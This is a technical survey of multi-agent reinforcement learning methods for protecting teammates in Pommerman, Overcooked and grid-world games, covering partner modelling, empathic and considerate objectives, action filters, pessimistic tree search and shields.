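Malysheva, Sohn and colleagues (2018) designed MAGNet for team Pommerman in *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Relevance Graphs*. One of their stated reasons was to know whether a bomb threatens a teammate. MAGNet learns how much other agents and objects matter to each agent's task, but it doesn't predict where an ally will go. It represents their importance as weights in a graph that links each agent to the other agents, bombs, walls and power-ups.

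One network produces the graph from the last three states of the game, the last two actions and the previous graph. Its training loss is

$$L = \lVert W_t - W_{t-1} \rVert^2 + \sum_{\xi}\bigl(w_t(\xi) - s(\xi)\bigr)^2$$

where $W_t$ holds all the weights at step $t$. The first term discourages sudden changes. The second applies when a listed event $\xi$ happens, and pulls the weight of the link involved, $w_t(\xi)$, towards a value $s(\xi)$ that the designers chose. For example, if a bomb kills an agent, the link between them gets a high target.

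A second set of networks then chooses the actions. Each agent and object starts with a list of numbers that describes its situation. It sends messages along its links, with stronger messages on links with higher weights, and uses the messages it receives to update its numbers. After five rounds, each agent's numbers determine its action.

The complete system won 71.3% of its games against the standard agents, and the simplest version won 32.7%. A version that gave each teammate its own graph instead of a shared one won 62.4%. In one published example of a shared graph, each teammate was linked to a different enemy, which suggests that sharing may have helped them divide the work.

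A later version, *MAGNet* (Malysheva, Kudenko and Shpilman, 2020), won 76.3% of its games after longer training. It could learn without the event term, but learned faster and played better with it. The paper gives example targets of 100 for killing an enemy and 25 for picking up a bomb, but none for harming an ally. A high weight also doesn't show whether a bomb matters because it may kill a teammate or because it may kill an enemy. Both papers measured wins, but neither checked whether the graph kept teammates alive.

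### Models trained only on the agent's own reward

An agent often can't see what other players are doing, so it has no correct answers to learn from. The algorithm in *Decision-making with Speculative Opponent Models*, called DOMAC, trains its predictions only by whether they help the agent earn reward. Each agent has one model $\mu_k$ for each enemy $k$, which guesses that enemy's action from the agent's own observation $o$. The policy $\pi$ says what to do for each combination of guesses $\hat a$, and the agent weighs these answers by how likely the combination is:

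$$\rho(a \mid o) = \sum_{\hat a} \pi(a \mid \hat a, o)\prod_k \mu_k(\hat a_k \mid o)$$

Two Pommerman enemies have 36 possible pairs of actions, and the algorithm samples 25 of them to save time. When the agent's reward is higher or lower than usual, training adjusts both the policy and the guesses.

In team Pommerman, DOMAC earned an average return of 0.87 on a scale from −1 to 1, which corresponds to winning about 94% of games. It learned almost as fast as a version that used the enemies' real policies. The enemies followed fixed policies, and the agents had no model of their teammate.

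An ally model trained in this way would learn to predict the ally's moves only where they affect the agent's reward. If the ally's death rarely changed the result, training would teach the model little about where the ally runs when it sees a bomb.

| Method | Pommerman test | Whom the model covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra prediction task | One against one | The enemy | More reward than A3C |
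| Relevance graph | Two against two | The ally and both enemies | 71.3% wins, later 76.3% |
| Speculative opponent models | Two against two | Both enemies | About 94% wins |

The win rates aren't directly comparable, because the experiments differed in training and in how much of the board agents could see. All three omit how often an agent killed its ally.

### Recognising a partner's strategy during play

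An agent paired with an unfamiliar teammate has to work out quickly what kind of partner it has. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents TALENTS, an agent that does this in Overcooked. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes the same method more fully.

Training for TALENTS starts with recorded games between many different agents. One network compresses a stretch of an agent's behavior into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and a second network uses the code and the current observation to predict the agent's next few actions. Agents with similar strategies get similar codes, so a clustering algorithm can sort the codes into types. The second network can also act as a partner of any type. TALENTS trains with these generated partners and learns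 which actions to favor or avoid with each type.

During play, TALENTS gives each of the $K$ types a weight, at first $1/K$. After every step, it checks how much probability each type gave to the action that the partner actually took, $p_c$, and updates the weights:

$$\tilde w_c \propto w_c\, p_c^{\,\eta}, \qquad w_c \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the weights $\tilde w_c$ add up to 1. TALENTS then plays its response to the type with the highest weight.

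The small share $\alpha/K$ lets the agent adjust quickly when its partner changes strategy. Suppose there are two types and $\eta = 1$, and the right type gives each of the partner's actions a probability of 0.8 while the wrong one gives it 0.2. After ten steps without sharing, the right type has about a million times the weight of the other. If the partner then switches to the other type, the agent needs to see eleven more actions before it favors that type. With $\alpha = 0.05$, it needs three. In an experiment where the partner changed halfway through the game, a version of TALENTS without sharing failed to adjust and scored less in the second half.

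The main test used 12 held-out partners with different preferences, in a harder version of Overcooked with two recipes and time limits on orders. One baseline, GAMMA, also trains with generated partners but doesn't sort them into types. The other baseline is a best-response agent, a single policy trained to play well with a whole population. The researchers trained each method with three different populations. The table gives the average scores from the fuller account.

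| Layout | TALENTS | GAMMA | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 758 | 624 | 445 |
| Hallway | 640 | 542 | 420 |
| Ring | 604 | 384 | 422 |
| Forced Coordination | 42 | 39 | 62 |

The choice of training partners had a large effect that the averages don't show. On Ring, the best-response agent scored 289 and 336 when trained with two of the populations, but 640 with the third, which consisted of the same kind of agent as the held-out partners. TALENTS scored 648 with that population. Training with the right kind of partner therefore helped the best-response agent on this layout almost as much as recognising strategies would have, though it made much less difference on Open.

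TALENTS did worse than the best-response agent on Forced Coordination with every population. Li and colleagues' separate figures for this layout are 28 for TALENTS, 41 for GAMMA and 70 for the best-response agent. In the standard version of the layout, a counter separates the cooks and one has to pass ingredients across it to the other, so neither can finish a soup alone. A weak partner therefore leaves the agent with almost no reward to learn from. The researchers suspect that TALENTS trained with too many weak partners. Its training method also tended to choose those partners more often.

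Withholding ingredients on this layout is a way of abandoning the other cook, which can't fetch its own. The scores don't show whether TALENTS failed to help its partners or the partners failed to use its help. Neither account reports collisions or how long partners were blocked.

### Choosing a specialist by the partner's intentions

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe and intend. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) introduces TBS, a method that uses a version of this ability to choose between specialist policies. In the paper's example, a guessing game, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and signals it to Bob with a letter. Bob gains 1 for a correct guess, loses 1 for a wrong one, and gets 0 if he bails out. Each Alice has her own code, so Bob has to learn it as they play. As the number of training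 partners grew, a single best-response policy for Bob struggled to adapt to them all, while TBS kept adapting well.

TBS first groups training partners by how well they play with each other's teammates. If $J(A_1, B_2)$ is the score when the first agent of pair $A$ plays with the second agent of pair $B$, the similarity of the two pairs is

$$s(A,B) = \frac{J(A_1,B_2) + J(B_1,A_2)}{J(A_1,A_2) + J(B_1,B_2)}$$

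If two pairs each score 200 on their own, and 150 and 130 after swapping partners, their similarity is 0.7. TBS then trains one specialist policy for each group.

TBS also trains a network for each group to predict what a partner will do next with an object, such as pick up an onion or deliver a dish. It trains a general network on data from all the groups. During play, TBS uses the specialist for the group whose predictions have so far been closest to the general network's.

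The test paired TBS with ten held-out partners on seven Overcooked layouts, including Forced Coordination. TBS did at least as well as a single best-response agent on six layouts when agents could see the whole kitchen, and on all seven when their view was limited. It also scored higher on average than two other methods that choose a policy to suit the partner. On the hardest layout, increasing the training pool from 5 partners to 75 helped both TBS and the best-response agent, but helped TBS more.

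The list of intentions covers only what cooks do with objects, so TBS can predict that a partner is about to fetch a plate, but it doesn't directly predict which way the partner will walk. An agent needs to know that to keep out of the partner's path. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that a poor list could make different strategies look alike.

### Does better prediction mean less harm?

A better forecast helps an agent get what its objective rewards, which can make the agent more dangerous to its allies. In the two-bomb example, the careful bomb never kills the ally and is worth 0.24 to the team. If the risky bomb kills the ally with probability $q$, it is worth $0.48 - 0.6q$, so the team reward favours the risky bomb whenever $q$ is below 0.4.

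Suppose half of the agent's partners are quick and half are slow. Without a forecast, the agent has to use the same type of bomb with all of them. If it forecasts correctly, it can use the risky bomb only with the quick ones.

| Risky bomb kills quick / slow partner | Ally deaths per exchange, no forecast | Ally deaths per exchange, correct forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% / 50% | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 20% / 70% | 0 | 0.10 |

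In the first case, the forecast prevents most of the deaths, because the agent would otherwise use the risky bomb with everyone. In the second, the agent would otherwise use the careful bomb with everyone, and the forecast lets it use the risky one with quick partners. The team's expected reward rises from 0.30 to 0.33 in the first case and from 0.24 to 0.30 in the second, so a higher score alone doesn't show whether the forecast made the agent more careful or less. In the second case, a penalty of more than 0.6 for each dead ally would make the careful bomb the better choice even with quick partners. The next section covers objectives that make the ally's welfare matter in itself.

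Teams also learn to use their own members as bait. In a StarCraft battle called corridor, six strong units face 24 weaker ones. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a trained team in which one or two units draw most enemies away and die while the others hide. The hidden units then attack from behind. *S2RL* (2022) reports a similar strategy, in which one unit lures most enemies away from its teammates. The paper calls this unit doomed but also says the others gain time to rescue it.

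As with the Hunter in MARL-BattleGrounds, how much the bait is harmed depends on what would have happened otherwise. Holding a narrow passage together, as the battle's designers suggested, might have spared the bait, but in an open fight the whole team would probably have died. In either case, an agent that predicts an ally is about to run towards the enemy can use that prediction equally well to help the ally or to hide.

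Better prediction doesn't always improve the team's score. Ni and colleagues counted how often each method chose the same action as the agent that had trained with the unfamiliar partner. CBPR matched that agent more often than TBS did, but TBS scored higher. Some mistakes evidently lower the score more than others, and average accuracy doesn't distinguish between them.

None of these experiments ran a direct test, which would be to train agents on the same reward, with and without a teammate model, and compare ally deaths per enemy killed.

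### Forecasts for unfamiliar partners

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* concedes that TALENTS can generalise only to new teammates who behave like those in its training data. With a completely new strategy, the paper argues, the agent should do no worse than if it played its best response to the most similar strategy it knows. The mathematical bound behind this guarantee limits errors in predicting the partner's actions, but not harm to the partner. For example, if the most similar type is quick and the new partner is slow, the best response to the quick type may be the risky bomb.

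The partner may also look familiar until it is in danger. Suppose a new teammate collects power-ups and moves around the board just like a quick partner, but panics near bombs. The weights in TALENTS depend on every action the partner takes, and in Pommerman only a small fraction of those actions would be escapes from bombs. An agent that used the same method there could be confident that its partner was quick until it saw the partner panic near a bomb.

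Weil and colleagues' experiments show how a mismatch can affect play, though only with enemies. Their second search method also explores alternative moves for the nearest enemy, guided by the agent's own network. With an untrained network, the agent became overconfident in bad actions. With a trained one, it won 91% of games against the enemies it had modelled, but only 66% in the official version of Pommerman, where the standard enemies behave differently, and ties rose from 6% to 32%. The researchers suspect that the search made the agent too defensive because it overestimated the enemies. Overestimating a teammate would make the agent not cautious enough, since it would rely on the teammate to escape.

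Neither TALENTS nor TBS can detect that a partner fits none of its types. The weights in TALENTS always sum to 1, so some type always has the highest weight, even if all of them predict badly. TBS compares networks that learned from the same training partners, so they could all be wrong about an unfamiliar partner. An agent could instead track how well its best type predicts the partner and choose the careful bomb whenever the predictions are poor, much as Bob can bail out when he doesn't know Alice's code.

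## Objectives that include the teammate's interests

Predicting where an ally will be protects the ally only if the agent's objective gives some value to the ally's situation. One approach is to penalize harms, but penalties cover only the harms a designer lists. Another is reward sharing, including social value orientation, which requires access to the ally's reward. A third is to estimate how good a situation is for the ally and add that estimate to the agent's own objective. This can cover harms nobody thought to list, such as shutting an ally in a room, but the agent has to assume something about what the ally wants.

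### Empathic Deep Q-Learning

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, had an agent judge another's situation by imagining itself there. Their algorithm extends deep Q-learning, in which a network $Q(s,a)$ estimates the future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. If the action brings reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, training moves the estimate towards

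$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Empathic Deep Q-Learning (Empathic DQN) trains this ordinary network and also a second one, $Q_{\text{emp}}$, which chooses the agent's actions. After each step, the algorithm constructs an imagined state $s'_{\text{emp}}$ in which the agent and the nearest other agent have swapped places. It uses the ordinary network to estimate what the agent could earn from there, and trains the second network towards a mixture:

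$$y_{\text{emp}} = \beta\, y + (1-\beta)\,\gamma \max_{a'} Q(s'_{\text{emp}}, a')$$

The weight $\beta$ is the agent's selfishness. At 1 the agent ignores the other, and at 0 it considers only the other.

In one test, a robot shared a small grid with a cat that moved at random. When they collided, whichever was above or to the right harmed the other. The robot earned a reward of 1 for each step it survived, up to 500 steps. A harmed cat left the grid, which removed the only danger, so a selfish robot had a reason to attack it. Over five training runs per setting, less selfish robots harmed the cat less often. They learned more slowly, but eventually survived without harming it. An ordinary agent given a penalty of 100 for harming the cat also learned to harm it less often. The empathic robot needed no such penalty, because it had learned from its own injuries that these collisions were bad.

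In the other test, a robot and a randomly moving human collected nine batteries. The first battery either collected was worth 1, and each later one was worth 0.1 less. Fully selfish robots hoarded the batteries, and robots with $\beta = 0.25$ took fewer than the human did. The split was most equal at $\beta = 0.5$.

An agent that imagines itself in its ally's place can attribute to the ally only what it values for itself. Pommerman's team reward has no separate penalty for an agent's own death, so imagining this would give the agent no added reason to protect its ally. The agent would also need a reward for its own survival, like the robot's.

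Empathic DQN also struggles when helping takes several steps. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, tested it in grids based on a Chinese story about a boy who smashes a vat to save a child trapped inside. The agent rescued the trapped person when the vat was close to its own shortest path, but did poorly when the rescue required a detour. Tong and colleagues conclude that its empathy is too weak, but the formula suggests a more specific cause. The formula values the other's situation only one step ahead, and $y$ assumes the agent acts selfishly after that. The first steps of a detour don't yet improve the trapped person's situation, so they earn no credit.

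### Be Considerate

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, reward an agent for the state in which it leaves the world. In the main version, the agent finishes its task before the others act. It doesn't know exactly what they want, but it has a set of possible value functions $V$, each of which gives the return someone could expect from any state, and a probability $P(V)$ for each. When the agent reaches its final state $s'$, its reward is

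$$r' = \alpha_1 r + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$$

Before that, it is just $\alpha_1 r$. The weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how much the agent cares about itself and about others.

Replacing the sum with the lowest possible $V(s')$ makes the agent plan for the worst case. Replacing $V(s')$ with the smaller of $V(s')$ and $V(s_0)$, the value of the starting state, removes the credit for improving anyone's position. In one example, an agent plays with a doll and then leaves it somewhere for the next agent. With the sum, it leaves the doll near most of the other agents. When it plans for the worst case, it leaves the doll where the furthest agent is as close as possible. When improvements earn no credit, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would make things worse for one of the others.

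The versions differ in how much the agent has to know.

| Version | What the agent needs to know about others |
|---|---|
| Empathic DQN | The other's position and what the agent would see from there |
| Average | Possible value functions and their probabilities |
| Worst case | Which value functions are possible |
| No credit for improvement | The same as for the average, including values at the start |
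| Separate weight for each agent | Possible value functions for each agent, with probabilities |
| Preserving tasks | The states from which others can start their tasks |
| Acting at the same time | Possible reward functions for each agent, with probabilities |

The task version doesn't require estimating anyone's reward. In its test, an agent had to put away the only key to a mail room, which five others might need later. With a weight of 1, the agent left the key in the nearest place, which two of the five could reach. With a weight of 5, it chose a place that four could reach, and with a weight of 25, it walked to a distant place that all five could reach.

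Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested the last version in a grid where two agents each had to build a box and leave, and both needed the same key. The acting agent learned while the other followed a fixed policy. With $\alpha_1 = 1$, the results depended on $\alpha_2$ as follows.

| $\alpha_2$ | What the acting agent does | Its reward | The other's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
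| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other use the key first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key lowers the acting agent's reward by 1 and raises the other's by 90, so it is worthwhile once $\alpha_2$ exceeds 1/90. Waiting lowers one agent's reward by 8 and raises the other's by 8, so the next threshold is 1. Above 1, the agent makes sacrifices that don't improve the combined result.

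### Choosing a route through a corridor

The same arithmetic applies to trapping a teammate. Suppose an agent in a corridor and its ally in a side room both want to reach the same exit. Each loses 1 point per step until it gets there or the game ends after 30 steps. The agent can take a short route or a long one, and it can't turn back on either. Its first step on the short route pushes a crate into the ally's doorway and traps the ally, while the long route leaves the door clear.

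| Route | Agent's return | Ally's return |
|---|---|---|
| Short | −4 | −30 |
| Long | −10 | −6 |

If the agent gives its own return a weight of 1 and its ally's a weight of $w$, it takes the long route when

$$-10 - 6w > -4 - 30w$$

which means $w > 0.25$. Empathic DQN gives the two returns weights of $\beta$ and $1-\beta$, so without discounting it would switch routes when $\beta$ falls below 0.8. As with a penalty, the threshold is the agent's extra cost divided by the harm it expects to prevent, here 6/24.

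This calculation depends on an accurate estimate of harm. Suppose the ally can reach the exit just as quickly through a second door in the side room, but it wants a medical kit that it can reach only through the first. An agent that assumes the ally also wants to reach the exit will estimate that blocking the first door does no harm, so it won't take the longer route, however much weight it gives the ally's interests. If the room has only one door and the ally wants to stay inside to guard a flag, the same agent can take the longer route unnecessarily.

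### Projecting one's own values and skills

Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which follows the golden rule, can fail when agents have different rewards. For example, a robot may get a reward for plugging itself into a wall, but a cat would not. They suggest projecting onto others only the rewards that most agents share, such as those for avoiding physical harm.

Empathic DQN also projects the learner's skill onto the other agent, because its estimate for the swapped state assumes that the other agent will choose whatever action the learner rates highest. In the example of the two bombs, a learner that always escapes the risky bomb would see no danger to its ally, even if the ally is a slow stranger who dies half the time. One advantage over reward sharing is that the estimate comes from the learner's own experience and doesn't depend on how well a training partner escaped,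 so it should transfer to a new partner with similar goals and skills. The published tests didn't check this, because the cat and the human moved at random.

Tong and colleagues tried to avoid assuming that the other agent has the same task. Their agent learns $N$ value functions $Q_i$, each for a different set of random rewards. It then receives a bonus for how much its action improves the other's position, compared with doing nothing ($\varnothing$):

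$$R_{\text{emp}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[Q_i(s^{\text{other}}, a) - Q_i(s^{\text{other}}, \varnothing)\bigr]$$

The agent sometimes got trapped in a vat itself during training, so it could learn that it can reach few rewards from inside one. Because the empathy bonus is part of the reward, training also reinforces the steps that lead to a rescue. Agents trained with the complete method, which also penalized side effects, rescued the trapped person in at least 99.5% of late training episodes in each of the four layouts that contained one. With the side-effect penalty but no empathy bonus, the rate was at most 0.3%, because a rescue required breaking a vat, which the penalty discouraged.

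Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, tested projection on agents with different values. Each agent learns to predict its own reward, then uses that prediction to estimate the others' rewards from what they observe and do. In a five-agent version of Cleanup, two agents valued apples twice as much as the others. The poorest agent did better when agents judged each other by their own values than when they saw everyone's true rewards. When the agents preferred equal outcomes, for example, it earned 224 instead of 117. But even the agents that saw the true rewards did not give more apples to those who valued them more, so the experiment can't show how much agents lose by projecting when the difference in values matters.

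Limited vision caused a clearer failure. Agents that could see only the area around them still estimated each other's immediate rewards accurately. But those that preferred equal outcomes also used their own value networks to predict each other's future rewards, and they harvested nothing unless they had memory. Adding the same forecast to agents that knew the true rewards also reduced their harvest to zero. Empathic DQN depends on a similar forecast. In its tests, the algorithm could construct another agent's view even when that agent was out of sight, which a Pommerman agent can't do.

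A preference for equality can even give agents a reason to attack. In another of Mohamed and colleagues' games, agents could fire a beam like the one in HarvestPatch, which takes far more reward from the target than from the shooter. An agent that is behind can narrow the gap by shooting whoever is ahead. Agents that preferred equality and had access to true rewards either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and their average combined return was −1,935.

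### Keeping an ally's options open

An agent can also help an ally without guessing its goal, by preserving the ally's freedom to act. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, reward an agent for the number of states that another agent can reach within $n$ steps. The first agent has to observe where the other's moves lead, but doesn't need to observe the other's rewards. In one test, it could help by standing on a switch that held a door open. Across three environments, agents with this kind of objective did about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better.

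In the corridor example, suppose the ally can reach 12 cells if the door is clear and 3 if the crate blocks it. If the agent counts each of the 9 lost cells once, it accepts the six extra steps when a cell is worth more than 6/9, or about 0.67 points. This threshold is the same whether the ally wants the exit or the medical kit. But every cell counts equally, so the agent might still block a small cupboard that holds the one thing its ally needs.

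Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, applied a similar idea to a team game with friendly fire. In their dungeon game, a computer-controlled companion and a player fight enemies, and the companion's shots can hit the player. The companion tries to preserve the player's empowerment, which measures how much a character's actions can affect what it later perceives:

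$$E = \max_{p(a)} I(S_{t+n}; A)$$

Here $I$ is the information, in bits, that the character's actions $A$ carry about its later perceptions $S_{t+n}$. If every action has only one possible result, $E$ is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the character can tell apart. The companion gives a weight of 0.5 to the player's empowerment, 0.2 to its own and 0.3 to its influence on what the player perceives.

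The companion calculates these values during play by simulating the next few moves, so it needs no practice with a particular player. In scenes the researchers designed, it followed the player through a corridor and stayed off the player's lines of movement in a room. It also shot an enemy that was about to kill the player, and sacrificed itself when the player had one health point left.

The original formula did not reliably prevent friendly fire. Losing health didn't reduce the player's options until death was near, so the companion had no reason to avoid wounding the player. Salge said in an interview for Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017) that it would "shoot you once in a while". The researchers fixed this by making a character's actions more likely to fail as its health fell, so that every wound reduced its options. The companion also fled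 from the player, because it assumed that players act at random and might shoot it. The researchers corrected this by having it ignore player actions that would probably kill it. The evidence consists of individual scenes, with no count of how often the companion hit the player before or after these changes.

### Whose interests to include

Protecting one ally's options can harm another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained assistants to help one user in grids that also contained a bystander. In 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective, the bystander had less influence over its future than it did with a randomly acting assistant. One assistant moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner behind a box, because moving the box would not have helped the user.

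Yang and colleagues then had the assistant maximize the sum of both agents' empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, this increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned less reward. A team of three or more would face the same trade-off.

Extending concern to opponents can make an agent stop trying to win. If its team's return is $R$ and the opponents' is $-R$, giving the opponents a weight of $w$ turns the objective into

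$$R - wR = (1-w)R$$

At $w = 1$, winning and losing have the same value. Smaller weights can also hurt the agent in games where players can gain by cooperating. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026), two agents that gave each other's welfare a weight of 0.6 learned to cooperate. When one of them met a selfish partner, it kept cooperating while the partner defected, and earned 4.99 points less per round. It did just as badly against a partner that could predict its behavior but gave its welfare no weight.

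Empathic DQN does not distinguish allies from enemies. It considers whichever agent is nearest, which in a battle may well be an enemy. A designer could give enemies a zero or negative weight. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, turned the companion's objective into an adversary's by changing the player's weight from 0.5 to −0.5. With negative weights for enemies, an agent that mistakes a teammate for an enemy would have a reason to trap that teammate, even when doing so brings no other reward.

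## Rules and search that block dangerous actions

Rewards, forecasts and concern for others influence which actions an agent chooses, but the agent can still choose a deadly one. An action filter removes dangerous actions, usually before the agent chooses. In Pommerman, designers used filters mainly to keep the learning agent itself alive, which makes much of the protection for teammates a side effect.

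### Skynet

Skynet came second among the learning agents at the NeurIPS 2018 competition. Gao and colleagues gave it a filter that forbids four things:

- stepping into a cell that will be in flames on the next step
- stepping into a doomed cell, from which the agent could no longer escape a blast
- laying a bomb in a cell that an earlier bomb's blast will reach
- laying a bomb when the distance to the teammate, counted in steps along rows and columns, is less than the two agents' combined blast strength

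Only the rule about distance mentions the teammate.

Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019), in *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a fuller way to find doomed cells. For each action, the algorithm looks for the shortest route out of reach of every bomb, and removes the action if a bomb would explode before the agent got clear. The algorithm treats unseen areas as walls and assumes that bombs and other agents stay where they are.

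Without such a filter, an agent that moves at random after laying a bomb in a typical starting corner kills itself about 40% of the time. At that rate, it has a 98% chance of dying by its eighth bomb. When trained against opponents that never moved, teams without the filter had no success in 5,000 rounds of 80 games, while teams with it learned to win.

Skynet also learned from extra rewards during training.

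| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| An enemy dies | +0.5 |
| The teammate dies | −0.5 |
| The team wins, but the agent is dead | +0.5 |
| The game is a draw | 0 |
| The agent picks up the ability to kick | +0.02 |
| The agent picks up an extra bomb or a longer blast | +0.01 |
| The agent enters a cell it has not visited recently | +0.001 |

An enemy's death and a teammate's death have equal weight. In the two-bomb example, the rewards for deaths total 0.25 for the risky bomb and 0.20 for the careful one, so they favour the risky bomb. When the teammate is close, the agent holds back because of the distance rule, not the penalty.

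The rule about doomed cells can also fail to protect a teammate. In the earlier corridor example, a follower blocks a bomber's retreat. The filter would eventually make the follower back away to save itself, but the follower could stop at the first cell outside the blast, leaving the bomber one cell short of safety.

### The distance rule on a small board

Suppose both agents have a blast strength of 2, which Gao and colleagues define as flames reaching two cells in each direction. The rule then forbids an agent from placing a bomb if its teammate is three steps away or closer. On the board below, P and Q are two places where the teammate might be.

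| | a | b | c | d | e | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | | | | | | | wall |
| **2** | enemy | agent | | | | | Q |
| **3** | | wall | | | | | wall |
| **4** | | P | | | | | |

If the teammate is at P, it is two steps away, so the filter forbids the bomb. But the rigid wall at b3 would stop the flames, so the bomb could hurt the teammate only if the teammate walked around the wall into the blast. The agent loses a chance to attack the enemy beside it.

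If the teammate is at Q, five steps away, the filter allows the bomb. The agent lays it and steps up to b1. The enemy, which has picked up the ability to kick, then walks into the bomb and sends it sliding along row 2. Four steps later, the bomb stops at f2, against the teammate. The teammate has walls above and below it and the edge of the board behind it, so it dies unless it can kick the bomb back.

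The teammate's own filter might not save it either, because Skynet's version treats a moving bomb as stationary. When the bomb is at e2, the filter finds an escape route through f2, the cell the bomb is about to enter.

On an open board, 24 cells lie within three steps of the agent, but the flames would reach only 8 of them, so the rule is too strict about where the teammate is now. It can also be too lenient, because a teammate could walk into the blast from much further away in ten steps.

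### Filters combined with imitation

*Accelerating Training in Pommerman with Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* tests how much of an agent's safety comes from its filter. Meisheri and colleagues first trained a network to copy the standard rule-based agent, using 50,000 recorded games, then trained it further with reinforcement learning over 100,000 games. If the policy chooses a move that leads into flames or into the path of a bomb about to explode, the filter replaces it with another move at random. These replacements can make learning unstable, so the researchers used the filter in only 30% of the training games.

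They then tested the policies in about 1,000 games per setting, with and without the filter. These results leave out a separate correction for repetitive movement.

| Policy and opponents | Filter | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, against standard agents | Off | 33.1% | 41.8% | 25.1% |
| | On | 60.3% | 9.9% | 29.7% |
| After reinforcement learning, against standard agents | Off | 34.7% | 37.9% | 27.3% |
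| | On | 62.2% | 7.9% | 29.8% |
| After reinforcement learning, against motionless agents | Off | 17.9% | 13.8% | 68.1% |
| | On | 34.7% | 0.3% | 65.0% |

Against the standard agents, the filter raised the win rate by about 27 percentage points, while 100,000 games of reinforcement learning raised it by less than 2, so the policy had evidently learned little about staying alive.

The games against motionless opponents almost directly measure harm within the team. Those opponents never lay bombs, so a team can lose only if its own bombs kill both members. This happened in 13.8% of games without the filter and 0.3% with it. The figures don't separate suicides from killings of a teammate. Each agent's filter protects only its own life, but when both teammates have one, each also avoids the other's bombs. An unfamiliar teammate without a filter would not have this protection.

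### Tree search with pessimistic scenarios

The competition's winner, HakozakiJunctions, and the third-placed team, dypm, used search instead of a learned policy. Osogami and Takahashi (2019) explain the method in *Real-time tree search with pessimistic scenarios*. The programs don't have time to check every possible future, so they consider alternative moves for only one step. From each result, they follow a single imaginary future for at least ten steps.

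In that future, each of the other agents moves to several cells at once, as if it had been copied, so the board becomes more crowded than it could be in a real game. An action that still leaves a way out is therefore likely to be safe.

The program then calculates a survivability $S$ for every agent in view. In dypm, this is the number of combinations of cell and time from which the agent could survive to the end of the imaginary future. Roughly speaking, the program picks the action with the highest score:

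$$\text{score} = \frac{S_{\text{self}} \times S_{\text{teammate}}}{S_{\text{enemy 1}} \times S_{\text{enemy 2}}}$$

When HakozakiJunctions calculates its own survivability, it spreads its teammate across the board just as it does the enemies, so it doesn't rely on the teammate to get out of the way. For the teammate's survivability, it spreads out everyone else, including itself. To save time, dypm assumes that all the agents stand still. It then divides the teammate's survivability by what it would be if dypm's own agent were not on the board. This ratio measures how much the agent is in its teammate's way.

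Suppose one enemy is in view, and a bomb would cut the teammate's survivability from 40 to 10 and the enemy's from 40 to 5. If the agent's own survivability stays the same, the score doubles and the agent lays the bomb. If the bomb would leave the teammate no way out, the score is 0. The search therefore avoids actions that leave a teammate no way out, but it will endanger a teammate if that endangers an enemy more.

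The search also overestimates how safe some teammates are. Survivability counts the escapes that exist, but an unfamiliar teammate that panics may not take them. The search would also miss the kicked bomb in the board example, because its imaginary future leaves out kicks.

Osogami and Takahashi tested how much pessimism helps by varying how many steps the other agents spread out. Against a version of dypm with no spreading, spreading for three steps raised the win rate from 36.9% to 77.8%. A fourth step cut losses from 5.1% to 4.2% but raised ties from 17.1% to 22.7%. In a separate set of 1,000 games, HakozakiJunctions beat Skynet 845 times and lost 7 times. The results don't include how often either program killed a teammate.

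### Shields

A shield is a filter on agents' actions, with a proof that it enforces a safety rule. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) build a shield before training from a rule, such as "two agents never enter the same cell", and a rough model of the environment. They treat safety as a game between the environment and the shield, and calculate every state from which the shield can keep the team safe forever.

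At each step, the shield checks all the agents' proposed actions. If the combination would take them out of the safe states, the shield substitutes a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible. For example, if one agent stays still and its neighbour tries to move into the same cell, the shield makes the neighbour stay still too. Any agent whose action was changed also receives a penalty, so that the policy can learn from the correction.

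The shield's guarantee holds during and after training, whatever actions the policies propose. It assumes that the model is right about what leads to danger and that the shield controls every agent. If two agents share a single row of six cells and the shield controls only one of them, the other could chase it to the end of the row and run into it. No state in this example is therefore safe against everything the uncontrolled agent might do.

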